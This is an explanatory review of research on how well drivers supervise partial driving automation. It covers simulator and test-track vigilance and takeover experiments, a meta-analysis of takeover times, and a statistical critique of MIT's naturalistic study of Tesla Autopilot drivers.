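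In *From Driver to Supervisor*, Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) measured how drivers' brains responded to sounds at different levels of automation. Thirty adults who had never used automation each took three 17-minute rides in a prototype Volkswagen Golf on a test track in Germany. They drove manually in one ride, supervised a Level 2 system in another, and in the third rode with a Level 3 system that would ask them to take over if necessary. On each ride they heard 630 sounds through headphones, all of which they could ignore. Ninety were distinctive noises such as laughter or a helicopter. The brain's response to these noises, called the P3a, averaged 1.44 microvolts in manual driving, 1.05 at Level 2 and 0.92 at Level 3.

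Earlier simulator studies that also used sounds people could ignore had found the opposite, a larger P3a under automation than in manual driving. Figalová and colleagues think the setting explains most of the disagreement, because a simulator poses no danger and doesn't feel like a real car. But Solís-Marcos and colleagues also used a simulator, and their result was in the same direction as the test track's. Whether participants had to respond to the sounds may matter too. Figalová and colleagues suggest that outside noises are more relevant to someone who is driving, or that the novelty of automation distracted their participants from the sounds.

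Their experiment also included a direct test of supervision. About seven minutes into the Level 2 ride, a safety driver in the passenger seat made the car drift slowly to the right, with no warning. Six of the 30 participants did not notice, although they had been told to supervise constantly. With so few participants, the true proportion who would miss it could plausibly be from about 10% to 37%. The drift was slow and harmless, so it was easier to miss than an obstacle straight ahead, but the test is still better evidence about functional vigilance than the brain recordings are.

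### Is supervising easier or harder than driving?

Many people expect automation to make driving less tiring. *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018), a news report on Greenlee's first experiment, calls this expectation "more than a little flawed". Yet participants in several other experiments said that supervising was easier. The researchers asked for ratings on all or part of the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire:

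| Study | Setting | People | Length of each drive | Workload under partial automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solís-Marcos and colleagues | Simulator | 20 | 5 minutes | Lower mental demand |
| Jalal Eddine and colleagues | Simulator | 27 | 10 minutes | Lower mental demand (10.3, against 19.3 in manual driving) |
| Scanlon and colleagues | Simulator | 28 | 60 minutes | Lower overall (7.0, against 8.2) |
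| Figalová and colleagues | Test track | 30 | 17 minutes | No clear difference in mental demand (7.4, against 6.8) or overall |

The setting fits the pattern better than the length of the drive, since workload fell in drives of 5, 10 and 60 minutes. Experience with automation does not explain the pattern either, at least in the first and last studies, where no participant had used it before. According to Figalová and colleagues' summary, results from public roads are closer to those from the test track. On Dutch motorways, Stapel and colleagues found that people new to automation rated supervising about as demanding as driving. On British roads, Kim and colleagues found supervising more demanding than driving, but all eight of their participants were members of the project team. People in a real car can get hurt if the automation fails, so they have a reason to put effort into supervising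 it.

This explanation has exceptions. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of 20 studies, describes a simulator experiment in which 184 people rated their workload similarly with and without automation. Those with automation still responded more slowly to an emergency and felt less engaged afterwards. Drivers' workload ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether they are ready to take over.

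Physical measurements are also inconclusive. In the title of their 2019 paper, Stapel and colleagues state that automation "reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load than manual driving." They suggest that drivers underestimate how hard passive supervision is. But of two other on-road studies cited by Figalová and colleagues, one used heart-rate variability and found lower workload under Level 2 automation, and the other used brain rhythms and found no change.

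How attentive drivers stay may depend partly on what they think their job is. On the German test track, the car followed the same route at the same speeds in the Level 2 and Level 3 rides, but the rides differed in the single lane drift and in what the experimenters told people to do. Participants rated the Level 3 ride, in which they were free to relax, as clearly less demanding than the Level 2 ride.

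Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, report sleepiness and brain rhythms in 23 people, apparently from the same experiment, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence. Participants were sleepier at Level 3 than in manual driving, by about 0.8 points on a nine-point scale, and had stronger alpha waves. Level 2 did not differ clearly from manual driving on either measure. The drift may have helped keep people alert at Level 2, but the results suggest that supervising conscientiously takes about as much effort as driving, and that people become underloaded when they leave the monitoring to the car. Level 2 drivers who trust the system enough may supervise it as if it were Level 3.

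### Minutes or an hour?

The experiments also seem to conflict on how quickly attention fails, partly because they measure two different effects, an immediate drop when the automation takes over and a decline that grows with time. Only the second is a vigilance decrement. Solís-Marcos and colleagues found both in the P3, but the decline over time was unrelated to automation. Scanlon and colleagues likewise found that automation raised alpha waves but did not make them increase faster over time. In Greenlee's 2022 experiment, however, performance declined more steeply under automation.

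Evidence from real roads supports the steeper decline, so it is not just a product of simulators. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* summarises a study by Biondi and colleagues in which people drove a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac both manually and with Level 2 automation. The vigilance decrement was deeper with the automation on, and it varied significantly between vehicles, so no single figure will apply to every car.

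McWilliams and Ward reviewed studies that used drives of 2 to 60 minutes. They count Levels 1 to 3 as partial automation, so not all of these systems required the same supervision. In emergency tests, such as a parked van pulling out in front of the car, drivers usually responded more slowly under automation than in manual driving. Responses also tended to slow as an automated drive went on, and one of the studies they cite for this used drives of no more than ten minutes.

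Tests with repeated signals gave less consistent results. In a one-hour study on a real motorway, 22 drivers responded to a vibration more slowly under automation, and more slowly still in the second half. But when drivers had to tell two kinds of signal apart, their responses did not reliably slow. The slowing was also not statistically significant when researchers asked people to look out for a particular billboard or for red cars.

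McWilliams and Ward suggest that frequent signals may keep drivers alert by giving them something to do, in which case the test would prevent the decline it is meant to measure. This could explain why performance held up for Solís-Marcos and colleagues, whose participants had to detect a tone every five seconds on average. It is a less convincing explanation for the difference between Greenlee's and Scanlon's results, because Scanlon and colleagues modelled their task on Greenlee's. That difference is more likely due to how long each hazard stayed in view. A driver whose attention lapses briefly can miss a hazard that appears for 200 milliseconds but still notice one that stays for 3.5 seconds. This is consistent with the earlier experiments in which detection held up when signals stayed in view.

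Studies also disagree partly because they use different measures. Brain responses and sleepiness ratings change within half an hour in drivers who still perform almost perfectly. Eye movements can shift within ten minutes. In Jalal Eddine and colleagues' experiment, participants supervising automation looked at an average of 2.7 of the first three billboards but 2.1 of the last three. The number did not change significantly in manual driving. Billboards are irrelevant to supervision, so looking at fewer of them might mean fading attention or better concentration on the road.

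In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) found no significant trend over time in where people looked during automated driving. Their 34 participants used a simulated Level 3 car and had no other task. While the car drove itself, they looked at its information tablet for longer than in manual driving, but spent about as much time looking through the windscreen. These comparisons follow the paper's statistical tables, which its text contradicts in places. The study did not test long, uninterrupted watching, because participants had to take over and hand back control several times, and each takeover may have restored their attention.

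Experience might explain some of the remaining differences, but these experiments can hardly test this because most of those that describe participants' backgrounds recruited people new to automation.

### What a controlled drive can establish

These experiments can identify causes. When the same people drive the same road with and without automation, in random or balanced order, differences between drives are unlikely to come from the kind of person who buys such a car or the kind of road where owners switch automation on. Researchers also know exactly how long each person has been supervising. Recordings of everyday driving rarely offer either advantage.

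People in a simulator cannot be hurt, and on the test track a safety driver was ready to step in. This could make participants more careless than they would be on a motorway, although knowing that somebody is watching could make them more careful.

Participants also know that hazards are coming, and they get better at handling them. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, the more events participants had experienced, the sooner they looked at a dangerous oncoming car and the less likely they were to react to a pedestrian who never stepped out. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* lists repeated failures, empty roads and a lack of visual distractions among the reasons drivers may detect errors faster in an experiment than in real driving. It also notes that they may be slower in a fixed simulator because they cannot feel the car move.

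Scanlon and colleagues presented a hazard about every 37 seconds, far more often than on real roads. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of one automated vehicle on real roads that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or every 2.4 to 4 hours at 100 km/h. An experimenter would need roughly 100 hours of driving to observe 30 hazards at that rate. An experimenter could instead recruit many people and give each a single emergency, as in the experiment with 184 participants. The hazard is then rare for each driver, but those participants still faced it after only 35 minutes in a simulator.

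Experiments of this length can't show what habits drivers form over months. Jalal Eddine and colleagues cite a model by Dunn and others in which drivers first learn what the automation can do, then become more complacent and worse at detecting its failures as they get comfortable with it. If the model is right, experiments on beginners underestimate the problem. But drivers may instead learn where their own car tends to fail and watch more closely there, in which case these experiments would overestimate it.

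## Experiments on taking back control

Takeover experiments measure the driver's response directly, because a driver can watch the road throughout and still fail to act, or stop paying attention and still recover in time. Most of these experiments use simulators and begin with a request from the car to take over. Drivers do worse in experiments where the car gives no signal. Those experiments are a closer test of supervising, since drivers using partial automation cannot count on getting a request.

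### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a driver is reading a message on a phone when a lorry stops ahead and the car does not react. Something has to catch the driver's attention, perhaps movement at the edge of vision, but that cue is unreliable. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* cites work in which drivers who had to rely on peripheral vision responded slowly to a braking vehicle. The driver then has to look up, work out that the lorry is stationary and the car isn't braking, put the phone down, get hands and feet to the controls, choose between braking and steering, and act. After a swerve, the driver still has to stabilise the car.

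Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues found in *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* that all drivers switched off the automation within 10 seconds of a request, but that the order and timing of their actions varied.

Researchers usually reduce the sequence to one number, the takeover time, measured from the request or the hazard to the driver's first intervention. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) reports that many studies define that intervention as turning the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by 10%. In other studies a button press is enough. A driver who swerves into an occupied lane can therefore record a fast takeover. Drivers who never respond have no takeover time, so the average excludes them and looks better than it should.

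A fast takeover time also does not show how well the driver stabilises the car afterwards. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment by Navarro and others in which drivers avoided an obstacle after the car had been steering for them. They strayed further sideways than manual drivers and came closer to a collision. In *The automation effect*, a thesis on drivers' responses, Pipkorn (2020) argues for analysing this stabilising phase together with the preparation before it, but notes that researchers have no agreed way to score it.

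### Less time, faster but rougher

In a 2013 simulator experiment that many later studies copied, Gold and colleagues varied how much time drivers had to take over. Drivers with less time took over sooner but braked or steered more harshly. When drivers had more time, they used some of it to assess the situation, for instance by checking their mirrors.

Eriksson and Stanton found a similar pattern in takeover times when they reviewed 25 studies in 2017. Zhang and colleagues give their averages for the four most common time budgets, and subtraction shows how much time the average driver had left for the manoeuvre:

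| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

Drivers with the longest budget had four more seconds than those with the shortest, and took 1.9 seconds longer to act. The rows come from different experiments, so the budget may not account for the whole difference. But Zhang and colleagues find the same tendency within single studies, and explain it by distinguishing drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. People with plenty of time have no reason to hurry. A slow takeover is therefore weak evidence that a driver was unready, and a fast one may mean that the driver was in danger.

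Pipkorn raises another problem with the experiments by Gold and others, in which the request to take over came at the same moment as the hazard. Suppose any driver needs 1 second to see an obstacle and start steering, and a driver using automation needs another 1.5 seconds to put down a tablet and take hold of the wheel. If the request and the obstacle arrive together, the manual driver steers after 1 second and the other driver after 2.5. If the request comes five seconds earlier, both steer 1 second after the obstacle appears. The delay in the first case is real and could cause a crash, but it comes from the time needed to put down the tablet and take the wheel, so it does not show that automation has dulled the driver's awareness or skill.

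### The slow tail

Eriksson and Stanton also ran their own simulator experiment, in which drivers took over with no urgent hazard. Wang and Zhou (2026) report in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* that the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a long tail of slow responses. Drivers busy with another task took longer, and their times varied more. Eriksson and Stanton concluded that researchers should report the full distribution of times.

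The spread of takeover times matters because a car designer has to allow for slow drivers as well as typical ones. Suppose that takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve, that half of all drivers take over within 2.5 seconds, and that the time budget is 7 seconds. With a standard deviation of 0.4 on the logarithmic scale, the mean is 2.7 seconds and about 5 drivers in 1,000 exceed the budget. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the mean rises only to 3.0 seconds, but about 43 in 1,000 exceed the budget, more than eight times as many.

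However, the driver who took 25.7 seconds was under no pressure, and might have responded much sooner to a stopped lorry. Unhurried experiments measure how long people choose to take, so they can't show how slow the slowest drivers would be in an emergency. Averages from emergency experiments can't show this either. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from extremely rare cases, such as a sleeping driver, and that a safe time budget can't be determined from their analysis.

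### What 129 studies found

Zhang and colleagues combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, but the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of that range comes from what the experimenters asked people to do. In one study, people took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake for a bright red stop sign. In another, people were given a 60-second countdown to the end of the automation and took an average of nearly 20 seconds.

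Comparisons made inside a single study are more informative, because the road, the simulator and the instructions stay the same. These are the average differences across such comparisons:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A larger time budget | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s slower |
| A visual task with nothing in the hands | 0.29 s slower |
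| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| A second takeover instead of a first | 1.00 s faster |

Holding a device delays takeover far more than looking at a fixed one, which suggests that much of the delay comes from freeing the hands. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to requests made by sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, though few studies tested this. Age had no consistent effect, even in studies that compared people in their twenties with people of about 70. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate for slower reactions by driving more cautiously.

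The gain from practice makes results across the field harder to apply to ordinary drivers. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers came from drivers who had already experienced one. An owner whose car first fails after months of working well has had no such practice. Only five of the studies used a real car.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages. It predicts the logarithm of the takeover time, so each condition multiplies the time by a fixed factor. For a Level 3 driver with a visual task, an audible request and an urgent hazard, the terms are:

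ln(time) = 1.062 + 0.285 (Level 3) − 0.213 (audible request) + 0.098 (visual task) − 0.466 (high urgency) = 0.766

This gives 2.15 seconds. Removing the terms for Level 3, the request and the visual task gives the estimate for a supervisor who is not occupied with a screen and meets an urgent hazard without any warning sound or vibration. The sum is then 0.596, which corresponds to about 1.8 seconds, but this figure describes only drivers who responded.

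### When the car gives no signal

In studies that tested takeovers both with and without a request, drivers were about 0.6 seconds faster with one. Across all 520 averages, the mean is 2.75 seconds with a request and 2.40 seconds without, but only 34 of the averages come from takeovers without a request. These overall means are not a fair comparison, because studies with requests more often used higher levels of automation, gave people other tasks and allowed more time, all of which are associated with slower takeovers.

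Pipkorn's thesis summarises several simulator experiments on silent failures. Some used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead but leaves the steering to the driver. When it failed without warning, people braked later than they did in manual driving. Strand and others found in 2014 that adding automatic steering made this worse, but two other studies found little or no further effect.

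How an experiment stages a failure affects what it measures. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, people practised and then supervised a simulated car many times, for 15 seconds at a time, with their hands loosely on the wheel, and pressed a paddle to take over. This is a good way to measure how quickly a prepared person detects a fault, but it reveals little about someone who has stopped expecting one.

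### Watching an obstacle and not acting

Pipkorn and colleagues describe in detail the Volvo experiments, first published by Victor and colleagues in 2018, in which 21 of 76 supervising drivers hit an obstacle in plain view. The experimenters used a real Volvo XC90 on a test track near Gothenburg. A safety driver in the back seat secretly drove the car, a technique called the Wizard-of-Oz method, so the "automation" was as reliable as the experimenters wanted. Each driver encountered a single failure, after half an hour in which the car had made no such mistake.

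Drivers could first see the obstacle from the crest of a hill, 206 metres and about 11 seconds away. After roughly three seconds the vehicle ahead hid it again, until that vehicle swerved aside about three seconds before the impact point. That first glimpse is probably why the typical driver showed surprise so long before starting to steer.

The experimenters gave 16 participants written instructions and the other 60 more detailed classroom training. The examples of when the driver would have to intervene included objects in the lane. Reminders to look ahead began as a written message, and drivers who ignored it got stronger warnings with a sound or a red icon. Thirty participants also got reminders if they took their hands off the wheel for more than five seconds.

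The type of obstacle made almost no difference to the crash rate. Eight of the 30 drivers who met the dummy car hit it (27%), and 13 of the 46 who met the garbage bag hit it (28%). Only one of the 76 looked away from the road at any point in the last two seconds.

Some drivers crashed despite the instructions and reminders. These may have prevented other crashes, but the experiment could not show whether they did, because no group went without them. Tivesten and others later examined how the drivers had behaved before the obstacle appeared, and linked crashing to low attention to the road ahead, slow responses to reminders, and a gaze unusually fixed on the centre of the road. A camera system that checks only where a driver is looking would classify that fixed gaze as excellent supervision.

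With 76 participants, the true crash rate for similar drivers could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%. All the participants worked for Volvo Cars, though not on automated driving, and may have trusted its cars more than other people would. As in other track experiments, they may also have felt safer than they would on a public road. None met the obstacle while driving manually, so the experiment did not directly measure how many would have crashed without automation. But 55 drivers avoided the obstacle, so the manoeuvre was within most people's ability.

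### Expecting the car to act

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to the drivers' expectation that the car would act. Of those who crashed, 95% reported this expectation afterwards, and 77% said they had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to act themselves. They had been told that the car might not react to an object in its lane, but after watching it drive well for half an hour, they apparently expected that it would.

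Of the 46 drivers with high trust, 25 avoided the obstacle, so trust alone did not determine the outcome. Those 25 took the wheel and steered at about the same time as the low-trust drivers. The high-trust drivers who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who didn't, although the statistical evidence for that difference is weak. High trust may be most dangerous in a driver who has also stopped following the scene closely.

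Pipkorn and colleagues connect this to predictive processing, a theory that *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues) applies to driving. In this theory, the brain continually predicts what the senses will register. When a prediction is wrong, the person either acts to remove the mismatch or changes the prediction. A manual driver who gets close to an obstacle sees its image expand faster than predicted and brakes. A supervisor who believes the car is about to brake expects some of that expansion, called looming, so waits for more of it before acting.

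The visual angle of an object of width W at distance d, approached at speed v, grows at a rate of roughly Wv/d², so halving the distance quadruples this looming. A driver travelling at 70 km/h might normally act when an obstacle is 60 metres away. If belief in the automation makes that driver tolerate four times as much looming, the driver responds at 30 metres, 1.5 seconds later, with only 1.5 seconds left before reaching the obstacle.

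An experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and others supports this account without relying on what people remember after a crash. It compared drivers using adaptive cruise control with drivers using ordinary cruise control, which holds a set speed whatever the vehicle ahead does. When that vehicle braked and the adaptive system failed to respond and gave no warning, its users braked later than the drivers using ordinary cruise control. Both systems controlled the accelerator, but only users of the adaptive system had reason to expect the car to brake.

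One of the Volvo results fits the theory less well. A car is wider than a garbage bag, so it looms faster at the same distance, and drivers should have steered earlier to avoid it. They showed surprise earlier, at a median of 8.5 seconds before the dummy car and 6.5 before the bag, but there was no clear difference in when they steered. Each group had only 30 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Pipkorn and colleagues also consider the possibility that high-trust drivers register looming more slowly, but they did not set out to test the two explanations against each other.

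Waiting for the car to act may be less of a problem in other kinds of failure, such as when the car veers towards the verge and the driver can feel it go wrong. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras and others in which the car silently drifted out of its lane. Drivers coped better when anyone who ignored reminders to watch the road had to put their hands on the wheel. The evidence on other failures is thin. A 2023 simulator study, *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, notes a lack of basic data on how drivers react when the automation fails in a bend or brakes for no reason, even though the law assumes they will notice at once.

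### The same track with a request

Later experiments from the same research group suggest that drivers do much better when the car alerts them to take over. In Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues' *Automation Aftereffects*, 17 people drove a test track manually and also rode with automation that they did not have to supervise. The automation issued a takeover request five to six seconds before the vehicle ahead changed lane and revealed roadworks. Everyone took over without hitting anything, and they drove through the cones much as they did in manual driving. The result was similar after short and long periods of automation, though none lasted more than 15 minutes.

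Earlier simulator studies had found that people drove worse just after automation. Pipkorn thinks the timing of the takeover request explains the difference in results better than the use of a real car does, because these drivers had their hands free and their eyes up before the roadworks appeared.

In *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) again used the scenario in which a lead vehicle swerves aside. Drivers were asked to take over when the time to collision was either 18 or 9 seconds. None crashed, and those asked earlier responded more safely.

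Drivers told to supervise the car crashed in more than a quarter of cases, while drivers who were free to ignore the road did not crash. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of the takeover request alone, because it involved different drivers and a different kind of automation. The samples are also small, so even with no collisions among 17 drivers, the true rate could be as high as about 16%. But the direction of the difference makes sense if expectation caused the crashes, because a request gives drivers time to prepare and makes clear who is supposed to deal with the road ahead.

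Takeover requests don't solve the problem of silent failures, because a car can issue one only when it detects the hazard or detects that it is reaching its limits.

Two studies from 2026 largely agree with these findings. In the simulator study of hands-off Level 2 driving, drivers' manoeuvres were delayed. In Wang and Zhou's recordings from public roads, taking over often did not end the danger at once. In 78.5% of 2,031 takeovers made while closing on a vehicle ahead, the lowest time to collision was smaller in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. The recordings cover only occasions when the automation switched off, so they cannot include a driver who watched a hazard and never intervened.

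## The MIT study of Tesla Autopilot drivers

The term "functional vigilance" became known through a study whose results differed from those of most experiments on supervising automated cars. In April 2019, Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT released *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, which used recordings of people driving Teslas on their ordinary trips. They examined 8,729 difficult moments in which Autopilot switched off and judged the driver functionally vigilant in every one. The team called its results "surprising", Business Insider reported. On the Volvo test track, by contrast, more than a quarter of the drivers hit an obstacle in plain view. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the MIT team looked only at hazards that ended with Autopilot off.

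### Recruitment and recording

The Tesla recordings are part of a larger naturalistic driving study, which means that it covers everyday trips with no experimenter in the car. *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017) lists 29 cars, 23 of them Tesla Model S or Model X, and 122 drivers. Some participants drove their own cars for more than a year, and others borrowed a car from MIT for about four weeks. The project recruited people through flyers, social networks, online forums, referrals and word of mouth. It paid the main drivers of privately owned cars for the time they spent on installation, maintenance and questionnaires.

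The Autopilot analysis covered 21 vehicles, whose drivers seem to have been owners. When the team presented interim results in May 2018, *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say* (della Cava, 2018) reported that the participants were 34 volunteer owners with 22 cars, some of which belonged to couples.

A small computer in the boot started up whenever the car did. It recorded video of the driver's face, the driver's body and the road ahead, along with sound, location and the messages on the car's internal network. Some cars had a fourth camera pointed at the instrument panel. In those years Tesla checked on drivers with a sensor that measured force on the steering wheel, so only MIT's cameras recorded where drivers were looking.

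Drivers knew about the cameras, which could have made them more careful. In a comment under Rei's summary of the study on Slashdot, someone who claimed to be a participant said they found a flyer at a Tesla service centre and had cameras installed in September 2016. They said they remembered the cameras and paid extra attention perhaps 1% of the time. This is one unverified account, but it is plausible that people stop thinking about a camera after a few months. Participants could also ask the project to delete particular trips, so someone could have removed an embarrassing near miss, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

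### How the team judged each case

Participants drove 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them (about 112,400 miles) on Autopilot. The team annotated 18,928 disengagements. Drivers initiated almost all of them. In the interim results, the car had initiated only 0.5% of nearly 20,000 disengagements. Drivers' reasons for disengaging ranged from planned manoeuvres to complicated traffic.

Annotators first decided whether each disengagement involved a "tricky situation", a challenging scenario that could in theory have led to a crash. MobileSyrup's *MIT study determines Tesla drivers remain vigilant when using Autopilot* (2019) gives curves, other cars and being close to a wall as examples. The annotators found a tricky situation in 8,729 disengagements, or 46%. Several people then judged whether the driver had anticipated the problem or responded in time to the "critical signal", continuing until they agreed.

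Applying the team's one-second limit for a timely response takes judgment, and the paper's abstract describes the annotation as subjective. When a car in the next lane drifts gradually across the line, an annotator has to choose the video frame in which it becomes a critical signal. Moving that frame half a second later turns a late response of 1.3 seconds into a timely one of 0.8. Agreement between annotators is only a partial safeguard, since they may all be biased in the same direction, especially if they can see that the episode ended harmlessly.

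Published accounts of the study disagree about the number of tricky situations. The abstract gives 8,729 and Rei gives 8,682. MobileSyrup's counts appear to explain the gap, because they include 47 corrections that the vehicle made and the driver did not:

| Type of case | Number | Share of driver-started cases |
|---|---|---|
| Driver acted before the problem developed | 7,869 | 90.6% |
| Other cases started by the driver | 813 | 9.4% |
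| All cases started by the driver | 8,682 | 100% |
| Cases started by the vehicle | 47 | |
| All tricky situations | 8,729 | |

MobileSyrup calls all 813 other driver-started cases rapid corrections. Rei divides them into rapid, timely responses (4.5%) and an undefined "other" category (4.9%). By Rei's figures, only about 390 cases clearly show how fast a driver reacted to something already happening.

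In the 7,869 anticipated cases, the driver acted before there was a signal to respond to, and so could not have been late. The total of 8,729 cases is therefore mostly evidence of good self-regulation, which is the second half of the definition. It is only weak evidence that these drivers would brake for a stationary lorry that Autopilot ignored.

### Hazards that left no disengagement

The team found its cases by looking for disengagements, so whether a hazard entered the sample depended on how it ended:

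| Did the driver notice the hazard? | What happened next | In the sample? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, in time | Driver took over | Yes, as a success |
| Yes, but late | Driver took over | Yes, as a failure |
| Yes | Driver watched while the car coped | No |
| No | Car coped | No |
| No | Hazard cleared by luck | No |
| No | Car switched the automation off, or crashed | Yes |

A made-up example shows how many missed hazards this could hide. Drivers meet 10,000 hazards and fail to notice 1,000. The car or luck prevents a problem in 999 of those cases, and in the other one the driver grabs the wheel late. If drivers take over in time for the 9,000 hazards they notice, the sample contains 9,000 successes and one failure. Drivers then appear to respond in time to 99.99% of hazards, although they noticed only 90%.

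The sample also omits drivers who noticed a hazard, stayed ready and sensibly let the car handle it. Including them couldn't raise the recorded success rate, which is already 100%, so any correction for missing cases can only lower the rate or leave it unchanged.

Careful drivers also count for more in a sample of this kind. If one driver takes over in 90 of 100 hazards and another in 30 of 100, the first contributes three-quarters of the cases. Counts of disengagements in self-driving test cars have a related problem, because they reflect the driver's temperament as well as the car's limits. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) reports that human drivers started an average of 86% of the disengagements in the 2022 and 2023 test reports, in some cases out of "an abundance of caution". Only 4% of the reports contained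 distinct descriptions of what had happened.

The project's recordings could have reduced the problem. In the 2017 design paper, Fridman and colleagues criticised earlier naturalistic studies for analysing only short episodes around crashes and near-crashes. They wanted to examine whole trips. The forward camera ran throughout, so annotators could have searched the road video for hazards without knowing whether the driver took over, and then watched the video of the driver. At 60 mph, 112,400 miles is almost 1,900 hours of footage, but a random sample of hours would have been enough to estimate how often drivers missed a hazard.

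### What zero failures can rule out

Even with a perfect sample, 8,729 cases without a failure would leave room for a fairly high failure rate. If each case has a probability *p* of failure, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this equal to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

With *n* = 8,729, *p* is about 0.00034, or one failure in 2,900 tricky situations. The limit of three failures in 112,400 miles is about one every 37,500 miles.

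Crashes are far rarer than that. US police record roughly six million crashes a year over a little more than three trillion miles of driving, or about one every 500,000 miles. The study therefore cannot rule out vigilance failures that happen about 13 times as often as crashes do in ordinary driving.

Most failures of vigilance probably don't lead to a crash, though. If one failure in ten did, the limit would be one crash every 375,000 miles, which is worse than the national average. If one in a hundred did, it would be one every 3.75 million miles, which is much better. The study contains no failures, so it gives no way of choosing between these figures. The national average is also a lenient standard, because the MIT drivers used Autopilot mostly at highway speeds, and highways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

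There were no crashes in the data either, as Edward Niedermeyer noted in The Drive. That doesn't depend on the annotators' judgment, but it is weak evidence. At one crash every 500,000 miles, a group driving 112,400 miles would average 0.22 crashes and have an 80% chance of none. If supervising Autopilot made crashes five times as frequent, the group would have about a 32% chance of none. To show with 95% confidence that failures happen no more than once every 500,000 miles, researchers would need 1.5 million Autopilot miles without a failure, about 13 times what the MIT team had.

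The limits are looser still for the cases that most resemble an emergency:

| Cases with no recorded failure | Number | Highest failure rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| All tricky situations | 8,729 | 1 in 2,900 |
| Rapid responses, on Rei's figures | About 390 | 1 in 130 |
| Cases started by the vehicle | 47 | 1 in 16 |

The 47 disengagements that the car started are valuable because they did not depend on the driver noticing anything first. But the driver may have received an alert, so these cases provide little evidence about failures that happen without one.

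All these limits assume that the cases are independent, but they come from the same few dozen people. Careless supervision may be a habit of certain drivers, in which case the number of drivers matters more than the number of cases. If the final sample had the same 34 people as the interim one and none of them was careless, up to about 8% of similar owners could still be careless.

### Why these drivers may have stayed alert

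Fridman and colleagues suggested two reasons for their result: drivers had learned Autopilot's limits by using it, and tricky situations came up often enough to stop them from trusting it too much.

The figures fit the second reason well. The annotators found a tricky situation about every 13 Autopilot miles, or four to five an hour at 60 mph. At that rate, even the self-interested driver in the sampling model would keep looking at the road. The automated vehicle that McWilliams and Ward mention needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, since MIT's includes takeovers that might not have been necessary.

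The Slashdot commenter illustrates the first reason. This driver had learned that Autopilot handled hill crests badly, and also watched for stopped cars, construction zones and exits, where it often followed the wrong painted line.

If drivers stay vigilant because they know where the system fails, a more reliable system need not make them less vigilant, as long as its limits are stable and familiar. But if they stay vigilant because it fails often, they will relax as it improves. Rei drew the second conclusion, that "the better the systems become, the worse the driver may become". Researchers could separate the two explanations by following the same drivers across software updates. If vigilance fell as tricky situations became rarer, even though drivers knew the remaining weak spots, that would favour the explanation based on frequent failures.

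Under either explanation, the result is limited to the cars of its time. Fewer than a quarter of the vehicles had even the second generation of Tesla's Autopilot hardware, and most of the miles were driven on older software. A driver whose current car needs help once a week is reminded less often that the system can fail and has less chance to learn where it does.

Drivers had also learned Autopilot's limits partly by using it where Tesla had not designed it to work. Niedermeyer objects that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious accidents, had found that the lack of hard limits on where Autopilot operates contributed to a fatal crash. A driver who tries Autopilot on an unsuitable road may learn something useful about it, but also puts their own life and other people's at risk.

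Niedermeyer also quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying that serious Autopilot accidents almost always involve experienced users who have become complacent. His remark is weak evidence against the idea that experience protects drivers, because experienced users may do most of the driving on Autopilot. A fair comparison requires crashes per mile for new and experienced users.

### Caveats and criticism

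Fridman and colleagues warned that their findings did not extend to all Autopilot users or to other manufacturers' systems. Tesla owners were unusually interested in technology, and the sample was small and had no high-risk groups such as teenage drivers. The researchers also listed the subjective annotation and the hazards that had led to no disengagement as limitations. They acknowledged that problems might emerge over longer periods and that functional vigilance, as they had measured it, might not translate into safety.

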